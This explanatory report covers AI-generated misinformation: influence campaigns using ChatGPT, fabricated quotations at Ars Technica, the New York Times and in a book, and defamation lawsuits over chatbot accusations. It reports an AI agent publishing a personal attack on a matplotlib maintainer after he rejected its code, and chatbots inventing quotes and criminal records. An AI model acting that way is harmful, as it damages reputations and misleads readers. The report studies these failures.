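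The two detectors disagreed about some articles, but this hardly affects the total. If GPTZero was right every time they disagreed, and the same pattern held for all the articles, about a fifth of Pangram's flags would be wrong. But about 2% of the much larger number of articles it labelled human would also be AI-generated, so the corrected total would still be about 9%.

The researchers checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. By contrast, the Disrupts article about Full Fact's benchmark carries a notice that an AI assistant drafted the text from the announcement and that the editorial director checked and approved it.

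The 9% share does not measure accuracy. Estimating how many fabrications newspapers print would require checking the claims in a random sample of the flagged articles and, for comparison, in a sample of human-written ones.

### News sites and the invented staff of the EFF

Some websites consist mostly of machine-written articles. NewsGuard had identified 966 of them in 16 languages by 2024, often with generic names such as "iBusiness Day", according to The Decoder. The number is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard NewsGuard looked, and a site with no readers counts as much as one with a million.

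In June 2026, for example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that had criticised OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, complained about a site called News-USA Today. The EFF's article, which Techdirt republished, listed five experts whom the site had quoted as EFF staff within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. The EFF has no such staff. The site had quoted them in stories on subjects including police cameras, an American missing in Japan and a fan's 3D model of a video-game character.

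The EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site published another story, this time quoting "Executive Director Jared Cohen", who does not exist either.

These inventions closely resemble the fictional Tom Hicks. In each case, the text attached a plausible name to a real institution to provide an authority for the story. The EFF can disprove these inventions unusually easily because it knows everyone who works for it, but a reader would find it harder because the EFF is real and does comment on police cameras.

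The EFF did not establish that a language model wrote the stories, and it objected to made-up quotations "whether or not they're using AI". The names are weak evidence that one did. Russell and colleagues found an Emily or a Sarah in most of the machine-written articles they tested, and the EFF's list begins with a Sarah, but a careless or dishonest person could have made up the same names.

### OpenAI's 2019 forecast of misuse

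OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of deliberate misuse, but by November it had seen only talk of using the model for spam and phishing. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI predicted that misuse would become more likely as the output became "more reliable and coherent".

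Machine-generated text has improved since GPT-2, and people have misused it. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, reports on an investigation which found that leading chatbots would still write convincing fake news on request in August 2026, and that ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate. That month, OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that were promoting a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

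In October, OpenAI described two further campaigns, and Antoniuk (2026) summarises its account in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these falsehoods reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials. But local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves.

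The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names, including republished ones, at about a dozen outlets from July 2025 to October 2026. One human writer could produce that many, at six or seven a month. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read a particular article. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

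This is the kind of misuse forecast in 2019, but on a smaller scale. OpenAI had feared huge quantities of cheap text, but what it described in 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI also found that false stories placed in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

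Making text easier to produce may not have had a larger effect because finding an audience is hard. When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, its investigator Ben Nimmo argued that an operator can generate any amount of text but will struggle without a credible way to put it in front of people, LAist reported. One earlier campaign used an AI newsreader on YouTube and collected about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

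OpenAI at first rated that campaign's reach higher because the campaign appeared to have partnerships with British websites. Other investigators later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. Estimates of reach can be too high when they rely on what operators claim about themselves. The operators in the October 2026 campaigns also boasted of successes in their internal reports, although OpenAI looked for outside evidence of those successes.

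The contrast between 2019 and 2026 partly reflects what OpenAI could see. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI could only watch public forums for signs of misuse. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can read an operator's prompts. It still misses people who use a downloaded model or another company's chatbot, and those who use ChatGPT without being caught. Its reports therefore give only a minimum for misuse, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that it has the problem under control.

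### Comparing deception with error

Unintended errors are probably far more numerous than texts from influence campaigns. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which Advanced Television cites, found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. If each had asked one question and the error rate was still at its 2025 level of 17%, about one respondent in 60 would have received a significantly wrong answer. The error rate may have fallen since, but people also ask more than one question.

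Many of those errors do little damage. Someone who reads that Francis is still pope will soon find out otherwise, but a forged document can be aimed at an election and released too late for anyone to refute it before the vote. Counting errors and deliberate falsehoods would not show which do more harm, because deceivers choose falsehoods for their effect, while errors are more or less random. Misplaced trust could make errors more harmful, however. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

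Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity now checks, and examines how much of it causes harm. The share reflects one organisation's choices about what to check, and it is not limited to text. A fair comparison would require knowing how many people believed each falsehood and what they did as a result, which neither the audits nor OpenAI's reports measured.

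The two problems also overlap. NewsGuard attributes part of the rise in its 2025 figures to networks, some of them Russian, that publish falsehoods on obscure websites for chatbots to find. When a chatbot repeats one of these falsehoods, the person who wrote the web page intended to deceive, but the company running the chatbot did not. The invented EFF experts are also hard to classify. Nobody had an obvious motive to mislead readers about who works at the EFF, but the site published another invented name after the EFF had tried to contact it.

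## Documented cases of invented quotations and false accusations

The EFF never learned how invented experts got into News-USA Today's stories, because the site did not answer. In other cases, a reporter, an author or a court has described the error in enough detail to trace it to the text or question that produced it.

### A blogger misquoted by Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent (a language model that someone has set up to act online on its own). An attack on him by name then appeared on the account's website. Shambaugh wrote about this on his blog, and on 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran a story with several quotations credited to the blog.

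Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written none of the quotations. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate material from AI agents could become "part of a persistent public record". In another, which appears in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he supposedly said that volunteer communities will need new "tools and norms".

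Benj Edwards, one of the story's two reporters, took full responsibility two days later. His statement, reprinted in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, describes these steps:

1. Edwards was adding material from Shambaugh's post to a draft, and tried an experimental AI tool to extract passages word for word.
2. The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment.
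3. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his notes as quotations.
5. He was ill and in a hurry, and did not compare the notes with the post before using them.

The source of the quotation marks is unclear from the statement. ChatGPT may have supplied them, or Edwards may have added them because he thought he was looking at extracts.

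Shambaugh had instead guessed that a chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and made up plausible quotations. Only Edwards was there, which favours his account, although he also had a reason to prefer the less embarrassing version. The false quotations fit Shambaugh's subject, as paraphrases would, but a chatbot with only the outline of the story could also have written them.

Shambaugh pointed out the false quotations in a comment under the article, according to OSnews, and Ars Technica soon took the article down. 404 Media dates the removal to the same Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts it two days later. The earlier date is probably right, because a reader of Shambaugh's blog copied a staff member's message from that Friday afternoon telling Ars readers that the site had pulled the story.

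Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". The site already banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. By the end of the month Edwards had lost his job, as Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

### A politician misquoted by the New York Times

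On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, had secured a parliamentary majority. Some of his new members had left the Conservative Party to join his Liberals. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that "these turncoats" should resign their seats and run in by-elections the next day.

The *New York Times* attributed a remark to Poilievre that he never made, according to Cyca (2026) in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. A spokesperson for the newspaper told Cyca that the reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it. The remark that the *Times* printed was the tool's summary.

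In its correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the *Times* calls the false quotation a "summary of his views about Canadian politics". That summary may be inaccurate. In the April speech that the *Times* now quotes, Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties, which is a weaker demand than immediate resignation. Unless he called for immediate resignation elsewhere, the tool changed his position as well as his words.

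Within a day, a reader called Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff on the social network Bluesky that the remark did not appear in any speech Poilievre had given in March. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication. Its spokesperson said the delay occurred because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. By then the false quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

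Afterwards the newspaper sent its freelancers a memo repeating that they must not submit AI-generated material. It called the memo a periodic reminder, so the error may not have prompted it. Pugliese, in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, noted that the *Times* had not publicly explained the Poilievre quotation any further. Cyca also thinks the newspaper was lenient. It had told the *Guardian* that it would not work again with a freelance critic whose AI tool had copied from another review, but she saw no comparable penalty for a bureau chief.

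### The quotations in *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026. Within a week, a reporter had found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections he examined. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* gives the reactions of several people the book quotes.

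| Person quoted | What the book printed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A remark comparing an AI model to a mirror | She never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two passages credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* | They are not in the book, and she considers them scientifically wrong |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | A passage credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are hers, but she said them in a 2023 radio interview |
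| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | A quotation about efforts to undermine truth | The first part is accurate, but he did not say the second part in those words |

A search for Broussard's words would find them, as it would the real sentence that GPT-2 attributed to Jefferson, and only someone who opened the cited book would notice the mistake. A search for the first half of McIntyre's quotation would also find a match.

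Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments of *The Future of Truth* that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He at first admitted to "a handful" of bad quotations. By October, he put the number at 26 (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*). The book has more than 400 citations, but a citation is not always a quotation, so dividing 26 by 400 would not give an error rate.

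He writes that the early hallucinations were easy to catch because they came with dead links, false DOIs or no source. The errors that survived read smoothly. He believes that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was using it to edit the book. If so, a quotation could have been correct when someone checked it and false by the time the book was printed. The book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and each use of an AI tool on the text was another chance for it to alter a quotation.

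Rewording fits McIntyre's half-accurate quotation best. It could also explain Swisher's quotation if the tool completely replaced a real remark, and Rosenbaum says the new edition quotes Swisher correctly. Some errors probably entered during research, since rewording does not explain why Broussard's unaltered words had the wrong source.

### From paraphrase to quotation marks

In each of these cases, someone used an AI tool on another person's words and later published the tool's wording as that person's own.

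| | Ars Technica | *New York Times* | *The Future of Truth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Blog post | Speech on video | Books, articles and interviews |
| What the tool produced | A paraphrase | A summary presented as a transcript | Altered quotations, by the author's account |
| Who should have compared them | The reporter | The reporter | The author |
| Who noticed | The person quoted | A reader | A newspaper reporter |
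| Time from publication to removal, correction or admission | Same day | 17 days | 6 days |

A language model generates quotation marks like any other token, and can produce them when they suit the kind of text it is writing, whether or not the words inside match a source. The model can reword the original even when it is in the prompt, as Edwards says it was. He had asked ChatGPT why another tool had rejected the post, which it could answer without copying the post exactly.

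A paraphrase is also harder to catch than a wild invention, because it sounds right to anyone who knows roughly what the person thinks. McIntyre told the *Times* that the ideas in the passages it had flagged were "concordant with my work". Perplexity made the same kind of error when it misquoted a union leader in the EBU and BBC audit.

Edwards could have prevented the first error by searching Shambaugh's post for each quotation in his notes, since he would have found no match. Stevis-Gridneff would have had to listen to the speech, which takes longer, but the tool had given her the link. A book's quotations have to be checked in the final text, because one that was right in an earlier draft may have changed.

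### What an American plaintiff has to prove

A false quotation can embarrass a person, but a false accusation can also be defamation, which is broadly a false statement to somebody else that damages a person's reputation. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must also prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of spite.

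The standard comes from a 1964 Supreme Court case about a newspaper, where a court could ask what the editors knew. When a chatbot writes an accusation, usually nobody at the company has read it, so a plaintiff has to show that people responsible for the system knew enough about the falsehood, or ignored enough warnings, to count as reckless.

Section 230, a US law of 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the law should not protect companies from claims about text that their own AI systems generate.

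### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT described it as a complaint against Walters for defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). The lawsuit was actually against the attorney general of Washington State and did not involve Walters.

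According to the court's order, ChatGPT summarised passages accurately when the journalist pasted them in. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not open web pages. When he tried the link again, it produced the false summary. Shambaugh suspected something similar in his own case, where a model without access to a document writes what such a document might contain. The foundation and the lawsuit were real, but nobody in the lawsuit was accused of embezzlement.

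OpenAI lost its first attempt to end the case, a motion to dismiss, in January 2024. It tried again after both sides had gathered evidence. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued, among other things, that Walters was a nationally known public figure. In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025).
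- OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. It had taken extensive steps to warn users about errors, and its expert said that it led the industry in trying to reduce them, the ABA Journal reports.
- Walters had suffered no actual damages, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction or retraction.

The journalist soon realised the summary was wrong and did not publish it. Nobody else appears to have believed it, so *Walters* is a poor guide to cases where many people read an accusation and some believe it.

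In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman calls the case "bogus" but worries about parts of the court's reasoning. The court seemed to suggest that taking steps against hallucination automatically rules out actual malice. It also relied on industry standards, and Goldman expects disputes over what those standards are to make future cases expensive. The court did reject the idea that a company is liable for every false statement merely because its model is known to hallucinate.

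### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the 22 statements he is suing over, which he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct. Others give him a fictitious former wife, a criminal record, and a guilty plea for shooting a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun. Starbuck alleges that the tools invented all 22 statements and the sources they cited for them. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

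Four of the 22 statements place Starbuck at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A Meta chatbot had made the same false claim, and Starbuck sued Meta over it six months before he sued Google, then dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The two companies' models may have formed the same false association independently, or Google's tools may have picked it up from news coverage of the Meta lawsuit, which put his name beside the accusation on many web pages. The court has not examined either explanation.

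Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and Adams refused in July 2026. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, a lower standard than federal courts apply. The ruling therefore does not establish that Google defamed him. Adams also did not have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the motion that it can.

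Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received each statement or in what circumstances. Adams answered that Starbuck did not have to name the recipients yet. Starbuck had described two people who approached him in 2025. One asked about assault allegations, and the other believed he had taken part in the Capitol attack. He also alleged that a Google AI tool had generated a response stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

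Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this statement while arguing that the tool constantly produced false statements about him. Adams replied that she could not assume in Google's favour that the tool's statements were never true. For the same reason, she would not disregard another alleged admission, that Google had deliberately engineered the system to harm people its executives disliked.

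These two admissions are weak evidence, even if they were enough at this stage. A language model has no record of other people's conversations unless someone connects it to one, and an exact seven-digit number is the sort of detail that models invent. A model also cannot learn its developers' motives by examining itself. Rosenbaum made a similar mistake in his article about the false quotations. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply, but a chatbot's reply about its maker is not a statement by the company.

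Starbuck's stronger argument is that he had warned Google. He complained publicly about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, in December 2023 and February 2024. Google's legal department then received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, but held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have prevented the statements.

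The letters' contents could decide much of the case. If the letters reported that Google's tools had generated the false claim that Starbuck was at the Capitol, and the tools kept repeating it, a court could find that Google had ignored a known falsehood. If they listed different accusations, Google would have known that its tools generated false criminal accusations against him, but not that they would generate one about a shooting. Blocking one false sentence does not stop a model from writing a new one. A company could prevent both repeated and new accusations by blocking answers to questions about a person's criminal record, but this would also withhold true answers.

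### Facts about one party attached to another

Starbuck says the accusations against him were invented from nothing. In other lawsuits, an AI summary seems to have attached true facts about one person or company to another. This conflation can happen even when the system has retrieved accurate web pages, because a page about a crime often names several people.

James Keene is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatises his story, in which he goes into prison to get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, contained the claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One version cited Wikipedia as its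 source for the life sentence, but Keene says the Wikipedia article did not mention one.

Google's system most likely confused Keene with Hall, who was convicted of kidnapping and is serving a life sentence. Keene's complaint alleges that in June 2026 an Overview still said he was serving life in Butner, North Carolina, where a federal prison has held Hall. A model inventing a prison location at random would be unlikely to produce that one.

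Keene also objects to statements that mix accurate and disputed details. He says an Overview reported in September 2026 that he had received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". His memoir describes a ten-year sentence for drug dealing, so someone who checked only the length of the sentence would find it confirmed, but the complaint says he never faced a weapons charge.

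Keene says that he complained to Google repeatedly from May 2025, and that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI platform. In court, Google argued that AI Overviews are starting points for research rather than statements of fact, and pointed to its warning that AI "may include mistakes". Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, finding that the two sides disagreed about whether the warning had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not answered it when Bot Mutiny reported the filing the next day. Keene will have to prove actual malice, because the court treats him as a limited public figure.

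Conflation can also harm companies. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview said the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued several solar lenders in 2024, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of the false claim. Cancelled contracts would be more direct evidence of harm than Walters had, and if the courts treat Wolf River as a private party, it may need to prove only negligence, not actual malice.

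A quick search may not expose a conflation, just as it may not expose GPT-2's false link between two real institutions. A reader who looks up Minnesota's solar lawsuit finds a real case and has to read the list of defendants to catch the error.

### Whether a warning is enough

OpenAI and Google both defend themselves by pointing to warnings that their systems make mistakes. Courts have treated this defence differently, mainly because they considered it at different stages of litigation.

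| Defence | *Walters*, after evidence | *Starbuck*, before evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings told users not to rely on the output | Accepted for this journalist | Too early, because the court did not know which warnings users saw |
| Nobody at the company acted with actual malice | Accepted | Too early, because the earlier complaints might show knowledge |
| The plaintiff suffered no damages | Accepted | Not enough to dismiss the case |

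Adams emphasised this difference in timing when Google cited *Walters*. She added that the test Google drew from the Georgia ruling requires a recipient to have believed the statement, but Delaware law does not. Starbuck also alleged direct warnings and deliberate bias, while Walters had argued only that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool and knew it could hallucinate.

A general warning that a chatbot can make errors may be fair notice to a journalist who uses it and can check the original document. It protects the subject of an accusation less, because that person cannot control whether users read the warning or check the claim. The warning also applies equally to well-supported statements and invented convictions, as a blanket AI label on news articles would.

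### Which errors people notice

The quotation errors were found because someone with the right knowledge happened to check. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and Iris searched for a speech that most readers would have taken on trust. Cyca asks about the quotations that nobody checks, and about misquoted people who do not want to challenge a powerful newspaper. A person may also let a false quotation stand because it is flattering or close enough to what they think.

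How hard people look affects how many errors they find. The *Times* reported more than half a dozen in the parts of Rosenbaum's book it reviewed, and his own investigation found 26. Ars Technica reviewed its recent work and found no further problems, but it published no details of how it checked. A growing list of known cases could therefore mean that journalists are making more of these errors or that readers have become more suspicious.

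Lawsuits are an even narrower selection of cases. The person must learn of the statement, be able to afford a lawyer and think the harm is worth suing over, and plaintiffs have a reason to describe that harm as severe. Starbuck says he fears an attack by someone who believes the accusations, and police have arrested a person for threatening to kill him. But he is also a well-known political activist, and the court's summary of his complaint does not connect that threat to any AI tool's output.

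A chatbot's answer may be visible only to the person who asked, unlike a newspaper or book, which leaves copies that anyone can check. The person it describes may find out only if the user mentions it, as Starbuck did when the woman asked about the assault allegations.
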